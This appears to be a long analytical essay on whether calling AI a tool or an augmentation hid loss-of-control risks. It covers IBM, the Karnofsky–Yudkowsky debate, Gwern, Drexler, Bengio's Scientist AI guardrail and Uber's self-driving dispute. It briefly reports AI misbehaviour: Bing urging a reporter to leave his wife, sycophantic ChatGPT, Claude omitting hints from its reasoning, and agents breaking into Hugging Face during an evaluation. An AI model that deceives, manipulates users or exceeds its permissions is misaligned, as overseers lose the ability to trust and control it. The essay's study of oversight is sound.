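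Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* reports on a June 2017 open letter to Congress in which David Kenny, the head of IBM's Watson business, rejected the "dystopian" idea of an AI "overlord" and said that AI would augment workers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a nuclear engineer can reasonably consider meltdowns and propose failsafe systems, but IBM wanted to hide the risks for fear of bad publicity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, said Kenny's remark that critical decisions require human judgment would be true only if people did the hard work of making sure that increasingly autonomous AI would stop and hand back control. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who now co-chairs IBM's Responsible Technology Board, defended Kenny and called the fears unfounded.

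IBM kept the slogan in its later principles, which say that AI should "augment – not replace" human intelligence, but it dropped the denial of independent agency. The current version still has augmentation as its first principle, and now also says that AI shouldn't execute harmful actions and should cope with the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems. If the word "augment" determined which risks IBM noticed, its list should have stayed much the same. The additions more likely reflect a change in IBM's products, since the new text repeatedly refers to AI "executing tasks".

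### When the White House asked everyone the same question

Companies choose what to put in their own principles, so a request for comments on topics set by somebody else is a useful comparison. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed AI's "safety and control issues" third among the subjects on which it invited comments.

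Talla, a company interested in chatbots for schools, wrote that AI would "augment teachers". Its representative discussed safety and control in terms of biased decisions, explanations for parents and the protection of children's data. This is a fairly good example of augmentation appearing alongside a narrow idea of control, though these are also sensible concerns for a tutoring chatbot. But Columbus Research, a small company that analysed student data and made software for classroom robots, worried that somebody experimenting with AI in the cloud could accidentally release a rogue system. Its representative asked "What happens if there is a mistake made?" and "Who would know?"

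MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, rejected the idea that either the human or the machine must be in charge, and wanted research on roles that shift between them. Its example was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. A blocked sensor caused the autopilot to turn off while the captain was asleep, and the two copilots had little experience of flying in such conditions. Bainbridge had described this kind of failure in 1983, and MITRE noticed the problem because it was thinking about how people and machines work together.

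Some of the most reassuring comments didn't depend on describing AI as augmentation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory called unintended combinations of legitimate rules the greatest risk of AI, but said the resulting failures would be "limited, controllable, and repairable" because each system did only one job. Google called many discussions of long-term effects speculative, but recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine learning written partly by its own researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, expected AI to change from a tool into an agent and suggested that funders spend at least 5% of their AI money on safety and related research.

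IBM submitted a separate essay. Futurism's *IBM Made a ‘Crash Course’ For The White House* shows that IBM rearranged the topics and put safety and control eighth. The closing remarks, published by WRAL TechWire, present AI as a partner rather than a competitor. Moving a topic down a list is weak evidence, but it is consistent with IBM's other statements that year.

The language of partnership did not keep long-term risk off the government's agenda in this case. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had urged officials to dispel "alarmist myths" about unemployment and extinction, according to FedScoop. The White House's final report still acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute that had warned about superintelligence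 for years, called the result "very promising".

### The economists' version

Economists treated augmentation as a question of who gets paid. *The Turing Trap* (2022), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, is the best-known statement of this view. It starts from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and argues that researchers and businesses have put too much effort into imitating people.

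He argues that a machine that does the same things as a worker substitutes for that worker, so wages and bargaining power tend to fall as such machines improve. The machines' owners gain wealth, which brings political influence. The trap is that workers who have lost both their economic value and their influence cannot improve their position. If machines instead help people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need those people, who can insist on a share of what they produce.

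Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more total value than automation. He imagines that somebody in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, such as herding sheep and making pottery. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement since then came from doing new things.

The market won't necessarily choose augmentation, partly because of taxes. Brynjolfsson argues that taxing labour more heavily than capital encourages businesses to replace workers. Suppose two companies each make $1 billion in profit using AI, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first company and its workers also pay taxes on wages.

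In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson warns that workers could lose bargaining power and that wealth and power could become concentrated. He doesn't discuss AI systems taking actions that nobody intended. He worries that workers will depend on "those who control the technology", which assumes that somebody does control it, and people worried about loss of control doubt that assumption. Concentrated power and loss of control could both leave most people powerless, but giving workers a share of the profits would do nothing to prevent loss of control.

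Leaving loss of control out of an economics paper doesn't show that Brynjolfsson discouraged anyone from thinking about it. How people presented his work is better evidence. Stanford's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* mentions Elon Musk's warning that a superintelligent machine could "take over the world", describes competition between people and AI as a "fantasy — or nightmare", and says this idea is distracting us from AI's true potential. It explicitly presents augmentation as a reason to pay less attention to a story about machines taking over.

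In the same article, the discussion turns quickly from autonomy to jobs. The economist Michael Spence points out that earlier machines needed constant human intervention, while AI tools can function autonomously and other machines increasingly supervise them. He says the idea of taking people out of the loop "scares the wits out of people". The article's next sentence is about economic disruption and the possible displacement of more than 45 million American workers.

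A Deloitte essay reviving Licklider's ideas also complains that people wrongly assume computers will soon outthink us in general, which draws attention away from how human and machine intelligence complement each other. It describes a chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs were better at directing theirs. But the essay also discusses a driver who died in May 2016 when a car in "autopilot" mode failed to detect a trailer. It uses the crash to argue for human judgment, so Deloitte's interest in augmentation led it to an autonomous machine's fatal mistake even as it dismissed superintelligence.

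Attention to jobs doesn't have to reduce attention to controlling AI. The Future of Life Institute's submission to the White House warned about superintelligence and also cited earlier work on employment by Brynjolfsson, who had served on the institute's scientific advisory board. The economists' version of the augmentation argument gave journalists and executives a respectable way to discuss the dangers of AI without mentioning control, but nobody has measured how many of them would otherwise have discussed it.

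### Were the companies right to say so little?

Companies probably described most of these products accurately when they left out autonomous harm. Siri responded to users' commands, and Copilot suggested code that a programmer could accept or reject. A long warning about loss of control would not have applied to either product, and might have distracted users from ordinary problems such as insecure code.

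This defence is weaker for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the company launched in February 2023 as "your copilot for the web". Within days it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The chatbot could only search and talk, so the harm was small, but neither Microsoft nor the reporter had wanted it to behave like that.

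The defence also doesn't apply to IBM's statement that AI wouldn't attain independent agency, which was a prediction. The limits of Watson in 2017 couldn't justify that prediction, just as the limits of checkers programs hadn't justified Samuel's confidence. IBM could truthfully have said that its current products didn't act independently.

Companies that wanted to build autonomous AI were generally more open about the risk of losing control of it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from "going rogue". At a Senate hearing two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed testing whether models could copy themselves and escape "into the wild". IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, wanted "precision regulation". In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*,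 Montgomery (2023) explained that this meant addressing specific harms, with stricter rules for riskier uses. She saw no need for a new liability framework, although Altman had called for one.

Rules about how AI is used work well when a bank deploys a biased lending program, because regulators can restrict that use and hold the bank responsible. They fit less easily when a model does something outside any use that a person chose. Montgomery didn't mention that case, but she was answering senators' questions about children and copyright as well as liability, so her omission doesn't mean she denied it could happen.

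OpenAI's founders were already worried about superintelligence when they started the company in 2015, partly because they believed that somebody would build it, so the contrast between the companies doesn't show that talking about autonomy made OpenAI more alert. Believing that very powerful AI is coming can lead people both to aim for it and to fear it, while people who doubt it will tend to sell assistants and talk about jobs. OpenAI also had something to gain from warning that its technology might end the world, because the warning was also a striking claim about how capable the technology was. Being open about the risks didn't guarantee that OpenAI would follow through on addressing them. It promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, but dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

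Microsoft fits the contrast least well. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, by then its chief scientific officer, also signed it, two months after the company introduced a copilot for work.

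## 2012–2026: the argument over whether tools are safer than agents

By 2012 donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about the Singularity Institute (SI), later renamed MIRI. SI's researchers feared that a machine much cleverer than people would wipe out humanity unless its goals fitted ours, and they hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, objected that they had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. He later steered a great deal of money into AI safety. He also wrote down what he believed at each stage and why he changed his mind, so we can check whether thinking of AI as a tool made him pay less attention to autonomous AI.

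### A route planner and a driverless car

In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent and a tool start with the same calculation. Given some data D and a quantity P that somebody wants to maximise, the program finds:

A* = the action with the highest expected value of P, given D

An agent then performs A*. A tool displays A*, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose a route planner estimates that a journey will take 40 minutes by the motorway, 43 by the ring road and 55 through town. It shows all three, and a driver who has heard that the motorway exit is flooded takes the ring road. A driverless car with the same software and data would take the motorway. Both rely on the same wrong estimate, but the tool lets the driver correct for it.

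Karnofsky thought practically all software either worked like this or easily could. IBM's Watson had acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its programmers could just as well have had it list its candidate answers with their scores. He therefore thought a tool should be our default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Such a tool would have no overall goal and so no reason to trick anyone. People could also use it to study how an agent would behave before switching one on.

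He answered some objections in advance. If AGI had to come from a program improving itself, he argued, a tool could stop after a fixed number of rounds of improvement. A tool that needed more data could describe the data and let a person decide whether to collect it. Others had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down to apply SI's theories either. This was his least successful prediction, because companies now sell agents as ordinary products and don't seem to think they are ignoring conventional wisdom.

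### Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's replies

SI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the word "tool" made a very difficult machine sound simple. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that we judge what a tool would do by asking whether something sounds like "showing someone a plan", but what the program would really do depends on how it chooses the plan and decides what to show. He wrote that the instruction to make suggestions and not do anything was "just more English". This claim about framing resembles Wiener's complaint that a comforting belief about computers hid their dangers.

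Yudkowsky found four parts of the imagined AGI that nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, search for good plans without checking every possible one, and explain its choice. It couldn't check every plan because there are far too many. Even for a Rubik's Cube, computer scientists needed about 30 years to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, and it still couldn't always find the shortest solution. A program searching for a cure for cancer will likewise return whichever good plan its method happens to find, and that plan may have properties the user never asked for.

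The explanation is a bigger problem for Karnofsky. A driver can understand a route at a glance, but a chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. No one can read all of that, so the program has to select what to show. If programmers have it select whatever is most likely to produce a good result, it selects text based on its effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

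Karnofsky answered that a tool's display step isn't an instruction to maximise anything. This is true of a map but not of most modern chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards them for saying things that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Although the chatbot was only talking, its training had shaped what it said to please the listener, which Karnofsky had assumed wouldn't happen in a tool.

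Yudkowsky also denied that most software works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs act, all without waiting for a person's approval. He thought people overestimate how much software works by suggestion because they mainly notice the software that does. If he was right, tools would seem typical even if nobody advertised them as assistants.

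He listed many people who had thought about advanced AI without settling on tools as the obvious answer, including I. J. Good, who imagined an ultraintelligent machine that would design its own successors. But SI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who read Karnofsky's essay before publication, conceded that SI had not answered the point about tools in clear writing. The tool idea led people who already worried about autonomous machines to explain why they expected machines to be autonomous.

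The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was particularly interested in oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises his objections. An oracle could steer its users towards easy questions, or try to simplify the world so that its predictions came true. Its definition of staying inside its box could change as it learned more. Even a perfectly safe oracle would give great power to whoever owned it.

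Bostrom also doubted that a program needs goals of its own to find a dangerous solution. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that had no proper timing components and worked by picking up radio signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to rule out. The circuit was harmless, and the researchers had time to examine it. But users of a more powerful tool might not recognise an unexpected feature of its plan before they carried it out.

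*Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, adds that the tool itself may be a user's most useful resource. If she asks for the best plan, the honest answer may be to let the tool run the project. She can refuse, but a tool that recommended giving up control would be working properly.

### Did the tool argument make Karnofsky less worried?

Karnofsky took the risks of AI seriously well before 2012. In a post that GiveWell (2010) published, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he had decided that SI wasn't a strong opportunity for donors.

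His fullest account of what happened next is in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, published in September 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. He doubted early on that AI systems would have to be agents, but until about mid-2011 he didn't think this mattered much. He gave more weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed SI, and he assumed that experts had good reasons for this, even if he didn't know them. Then he found that SI's supporters couldn't tell him why agents were likely, while friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool intuitive. His best guess became that the experts' unspoken objection had something to do with the difference between tools and agents.

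The 2012 essay is still quite alarming. Karnofsky imagined that SI had built a very powerful agent, believed it had proved the agent was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof. He put the chance that switching the agent on would lead to catastrophe above 90%. He described tools as much safer but still "dangerous", and called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising area for philanthropy.

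The tool argument lowered his estimate of how likely people were to need SI's work, because he thought they could avoid building autonomous agents. It didn't make him think such agents were safe. If anything, he was more pessimistic than SI about whether anybody could make one safe by design. The argument therefore gave him a reason to direct money elsewhere, even though he feared the same outcome as SI. He had plenty of other reasons not to fund SI, including the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080. He would probably have turned SI down in 2012 without the tool argument, though he might have felt less sure.

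Karnofsky began to change his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the arguments about AI risk rather than opposed to them, and that some avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious. The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised him even more. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought it similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. The critics who did object weren't using the distinction between tools and agents, although Karnofsky had attributed that argument to experts.

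Karnofsky came away from an AI safety conference in early 2015 persuaded that the strong hidden objections didn't exist. He decided that there was no established field of experts to defer to. He also now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make a useful agent easier to build than a useful tool. Deep learning had made it very hard to see why a system produced an answer, so he could no longer count on a tool to be transparent, though he still didn't rule tools out.

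This history gives only limited support to the idea that describing AI as a tool hides the risks of autonomy. Karnofsky saw the risk, but the tool idea misled him about other people. It gave him a plausible reason for their silence, which he then treated as evidence. The effect may have been real, but it depended on his habit of deferring to experts. He was also reconstructing his reasoning years later. His posts from 2010 and 2012 agree with his account, but they can't show how he would have acted if he had never thought of the distinction.

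Open Philanthropy then helped pay for a round of AI safety grants in 2015, and the next year Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He made the subject a priority even though he thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

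MIRI received $500,000 in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the funder then recommended another $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget each year, although most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers remained sceptical of the research. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that SI lacked impressive endorsements, and an enthusiastic review by one outstanding machine-learning researcher was later a major reason for the second grant.

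Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). We can't credit all of this to Karnofsky's change of mind, since he left in April 2024 and the rapid progress of AI would have alarmed any funder who took the subject seriously. He now works at Anthropic, which sells agents.

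### Why Gwern expected tools to become agents

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether tools would be safe. In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that the answer might not matter, because people would replace tools with agents even if tools were safer.

Part of Gwern's case is economic. People who ask for directions usually want to get somewhere, and would often be happy not to drive. A tool leaves the last part of the job to a person, who is slow and expensive. Suppose a computer takes one minute to prepare a decision and a person takes another minute to check it. If the computer becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 66 seconds instead of 120, and the person's check takes up 91% of that time. However fast the computer gets, the job still takes at least a minute. The computer's owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the computer improves.

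Competition makes this worse. A high-frequency trading firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't, so Gwern was not surprised by the collapse of Knight Capital, where faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. Gwern also thought that the American military's shortage of drone pilots was gradually turning the remaining ones into rubber stamps. Both could happen while everyone still believed that human control was a good idea. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expected the pressure to remain.

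Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. For example, a researcher who picks each experiment based on the last one learns faster than one who has to analyse whatever data arrives. A program can make similar choices about which examples to study, how long to think and when to look something up.

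Gwern's argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. The best possible agent may match the best possible tool, but developers still have to train the agent to know when acting is a bad idea, and Gwern acknowledged that this takes enough data. He also used "action" very broadly, counting it as a kind of agency when a neural network selects which part of a picture to examine closely. This may well make the network more intelligent, but a system could have a lot of this internal freedom and still be unable to do anything outside itself, such as deleting files, without permission.

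Large language models fit the economic argument better than the argument about intelligence. GPT-3 became very capable by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, without choosing experiments or acting in the world. But Gwern noticed that it could also imitate agents very well, because so much of the text was by and about people pursuing goals. Developers then trained such models with reinforcement learning and gave them web browsers and command lines, and the products became coding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives both explanations, that training for harder problems makes models behave more like agents and that companies want agents because their customers do. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because companies chose the training as well as the products.

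*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a related worry about language models that only give advice. They may do little harm by themselves, but an agent could use their accumulated planning ability as soon as somebody built one. After a long, safe period of tools, the change to agents could then be more abrupt than if agents had been developed gradually.

Gwern also returned to the route planner and argued that it does affect the world. Suppose 2,000 drivers can take a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes plus another minute for every 100 cars on it. The app recommends the shortcut to each driver as long as it takes less than 30 minutes. All 2,000 end up taking it, and the trip takes 30 minutes. If half had stayed on the motorway, the other half would have needed only 20 minutes, and the average would have been 25. Each driver approved her own route,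 so having a person approve every decision doesn't ensure that anyone is in charge of the overall result.

### Do people improve the machine's decisions?

The pressure to remove people depends partly on whether they make the result better or worse. The largest summary of the evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published in 2024. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023.

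People with AI did considerably better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. Sellers of assistants like to make this comparison. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. One experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews showed both effects. People using the AI were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

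The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that, more generally, the combination tended to beat both when people were better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know the subject better than the AI can also tell when to believe it. The team found losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions. Tasks where people created something, such as text or images, looked more promising, but only about a tenth of the results came from them.

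More recent evidence is mixed. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in October 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals using AI produced product ideas about as good as those from two-person teams without it. That result is encouraging for augmentation, but the experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether the person was still needed.

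The chess tournament of human-computer teams that Deloitte admired took place in 2005. According to Gwern, by around 2007 players in such contests were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People eventually contributed mainly by preparing opening moves. If other kinds of work go the same way, the period in which people and machines do better together may be short.

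These findings strengthen the economic case for autonomy, because a company that measures average accuracy may find that its human reviewers reduce it. This will probably happen more often now that AI outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023. But a reviewer may still be worth keeping to prevent rare, large losses. Suppose that reviewing costs $1 per decision in wages, delay and mistaken corrections, and that once in 100,000 decisions the reviewer prevents a loss of $1 million. The review is worth ten times what it costs, but a manager could look at thousands of decisions without seeing any benefit. The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues collected mostly measured ordinary performance and couldn't detect a benefit like this.

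The benefit exists only if the reviewer would catch the rare disaster. Bainbridge's operators were poorly prepared to do so because they had lost practice and had nothing to do for most of the day. A company could therefore keep a person in the loop, accept lower average accuracy, and gain very little safety.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to avoid the choice between one powerful tool and one powerful agent. He observed that researchers had usually imagined advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea taken from idealised models of human decision-makers. He suggested looking at how people actually develop AI, through research and engineering that produce systems for particular tasks.

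Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop and test new services. Together they could eventually do everything that an AGI could. In a talk transcribed by EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" took the place of "general" in AGI. AI could also speed up AI research without any single program rewriting itself, because the improvements would come from many separate systems and the people who managed them.

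In a line quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler called agents "a class of service-providing products" and denied that progress depended on them. This position is more careful than Karnofsky's because it can hold even if people build agents. For example, a company can sell an agent that spends an afternoon booking travel without giving it lasting goals or control over the company's research.

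In Drexler's proposal, safety comes from the limits on each service. A translation service with a fixed job, a budget and an end point has few opportunities to do anything else, and another service can check its output. Weld and Etzioni's softbot would have been safer with a separate program monitoring what it deleted. But somebody has to keep the limits in place, and Gwern's economic argument applies to them too, because connecting the services is profitable. If one program takes a broad instruction, plans the work, calls the other services and keeps going until it succeeds, the combination may behave like the agent that Drexler wanted to do without.

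Language models have also turned out to be less specialised than the examples suggest, since one model can translate, write code and plan a trip. This doesn't refute Drexler, because companies can still confine a model to one job at a time. But those limits come from how people deploy the model and may be easy to remove.

His proposal isn't really augmentation either. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he foresees "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". Bounded services could leave people firmly in control of AI but almost all of them out of work, an outcome Brynjolfsson would strongly oppose.

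### Bengio's Scientist AI and Mitchell's limit on autonomy

By 2025 companies were selling agents, and some researchers wanted to restrict or replace them. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and a dozen colleagues proposed a non-agentic alternative called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. In June Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

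The Scientist AI is meant to keep several theories in mind and not bet everything on the likeliest. Suppose it is checking an action that another AI wants to take. It gives 70% probability to a theory on which the action is harmless, 20% to one on which the chance of harm is 1%, and 10% to one on which the chance is 30%. The overall probability of harm is:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.032, or 3.2%

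If the operators set a limit of 1%, the system blocks the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero and allow it.

Bengio and his colleagues hoped to use their system as this kind of guardrail and for scientific research. They went further than Karnofsky by trying to design a training method that gives the system no incentive to choose answers for their effects. Yudkowsky had challenged Karnofsky on this point. Their argument is about control. They were worried about deception and human extinction, and their main requirement would still allow a Scientist AI to replace every scientist.

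It is still uncertain whether anyone can train a system this way that is as capable as the best agents. The guardrail also needs a good definition of harm, and someone has to choose the limit. If the operators raised it from 1% to 5%, the action in the example would go ahead. A system that can accurately predict the results of actions is also most of what an agent needs. Even if the Scientist AI has no goals, a user could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve her goal and carries out the answer.

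In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, also from February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued for a limit that doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. They ranked systems by how much the program decides. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At the middle levels, models choose which tools to use or whether to continue. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code by itself. They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

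They also cited a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong. The incident is a good example of why a human reviewer can be worth keeping for the sake of a single decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face itself during an evaluation.

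Mitchell and her colleagues considered physical safety, privacy, accuracy, fairness and misplaced trust in machines, but their main reason for the limit is again control. The limit is easier to apply than Bengio's proposal because developers can simply withhold permissions. But it is hard to decide where full autonomy begins. Many coding agents already write and run their own code, though in a restricted environment and for a limited time. A developer could keep a few restrictions, say truthfully that the agent isn't fully autonomous, and still give it enough access to do a lot of damage. Keeping people in control can also lead to deaths when they are too slow or make more mistakes than the machine, as in Shneiderman's airbag example. And a developer who observes the limit may lose customers to one who doesn't, so it would probably have to be required by law.

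### Unger and Narayanan's collaborative agents

The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) started from the future of work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, they complained in October that Silicon Valley treats AI almost entirely as a project for automating human labour. They accepted that automation is sometimes good, but thought that AI research neglects the technical problems of making AI work with people. They wanted to encourage a different direction mainly through the market, and reported that some businesses had become interested after being disappointed by their own attempts at automation.

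Unger and Narayanan proposed "white box" agents that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. To explain why this matters, they imagined a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs that no person could read. Programmers could accept or reject the result but couldn't easily change it, and they would feel replaced. Real coding agents produce source code because public repositories contain so much of it, along with the history of how people wrote and revised it. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record, so Unger and Narayanan want developers to record how people in those fields do their work, as well as what they produce.

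They also want agents that respond quickly enough for a conversation. If a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question, you are delegating to him rather than collaborating with him. Many current agents are designed to work this way, coming back only with finished work.

White-box agents could make autonomous AI easier to control, though Unger and Narayanan argue for them on other grounds. A lawyer who sees that an agent has assumed the wrong jurisdiction can stop it before it drafts the contract. However, the steps an agent displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A convincing but incomplete record could make the lawyer check less carefully. By 2016, Karnofsky had stopped assuming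 that developers could make deep learning transparent, which was one of his reasons for no longer seeing tools as the likely default.

Speed has a similar drawback. A fast agent keeps the person involved but gives her less time to think about each step. Bainbridge had wanted machines to slow down when people had to check them.

The economic objection is more serious. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already rushing to record how people work in order to replace them. They mention Meta, which has been studying its own employees, and the data company Mercor. The same records could be used to train a collaborator or a substitute, and a company will usually choose whichever costs less for the same result. If the AI does better alone, as it did with the hotel reviews, companies won't necessarily have a financial reason to choose collaboration. Unger and Narayanan could reasonably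 reply that better-designed agents would change those results, since most of the experiments tested systems that weren't built for teamwork, but developers haven't yet shown this.

Narayanan's interest in augmentation hasn't stopped him from thinking about control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay, he and Sayash Kapoor discussed catastrophic misalignment, considered it speculative, and predicted that more and more of people's work would consist of controlling AI. His programme with Unger concentrates on labour because he has considered misalignment and thinks it less pressing. Readers who disagree can't argue that the word "augmentation" blinded him to that risk.

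## 2016–2026: laws that treat assistance differently from autonomy

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco and argued that the cars weren't legally autonomous. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and Uber hadn't applied for one. If its cars only assisted a driver, the testing rules didn't require Uber to report accidents to the state. A law like this makes the effect of a description unusually easy to see, because the description can determine whether a regulator receives accident reports.

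### Uber and the driving levels

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund, describes them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
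| 0 | Nothing | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with one part of driving, such as speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Helps with several parts at once | Watch the road and stay engaged |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road | Stand by to take over |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain places or conditions | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives by itself everywhere | Nothing |

The important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the car takes over watching the road from the driver. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do.

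California's vehicle code makes nearly the same distinction. An autonomous vehicle has technology that can drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The code excludes systems that provide driver assistance and can't drive without such monitoring. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, the head of Uber's self-driving programme relied on both passages. He said Uber's cars needed a person to monitor them at all times, so they worked like Tesla's Autopilot, which the state allowed without a permit. He denied that he was looking for a loophole. In an email that Gizmodo Australia quotes, he told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that getting a permit "reinforces the misperception that we are an AV".

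The DMV thought Uber was testing autonomous technology even though a person sat behind the wheel. Its testing permits were meant for cars with a person behind the wheel. The two sides also disagreed about when the state had found out about the cars. Levandowski said officials had known about them for over a month, but according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*, the DMV's Brian Soublet said it had found out about the programme on 12 December.

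One of Uber's cars ran a red light on the first day. Uber blamed human error and suspended the driver, as we would expect from a company that says its software only assists. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported, citing internal documents and two employees, that the car had been driving itself at the time. If so, describing the system as assistance helped Uber wrongly blame the driver.

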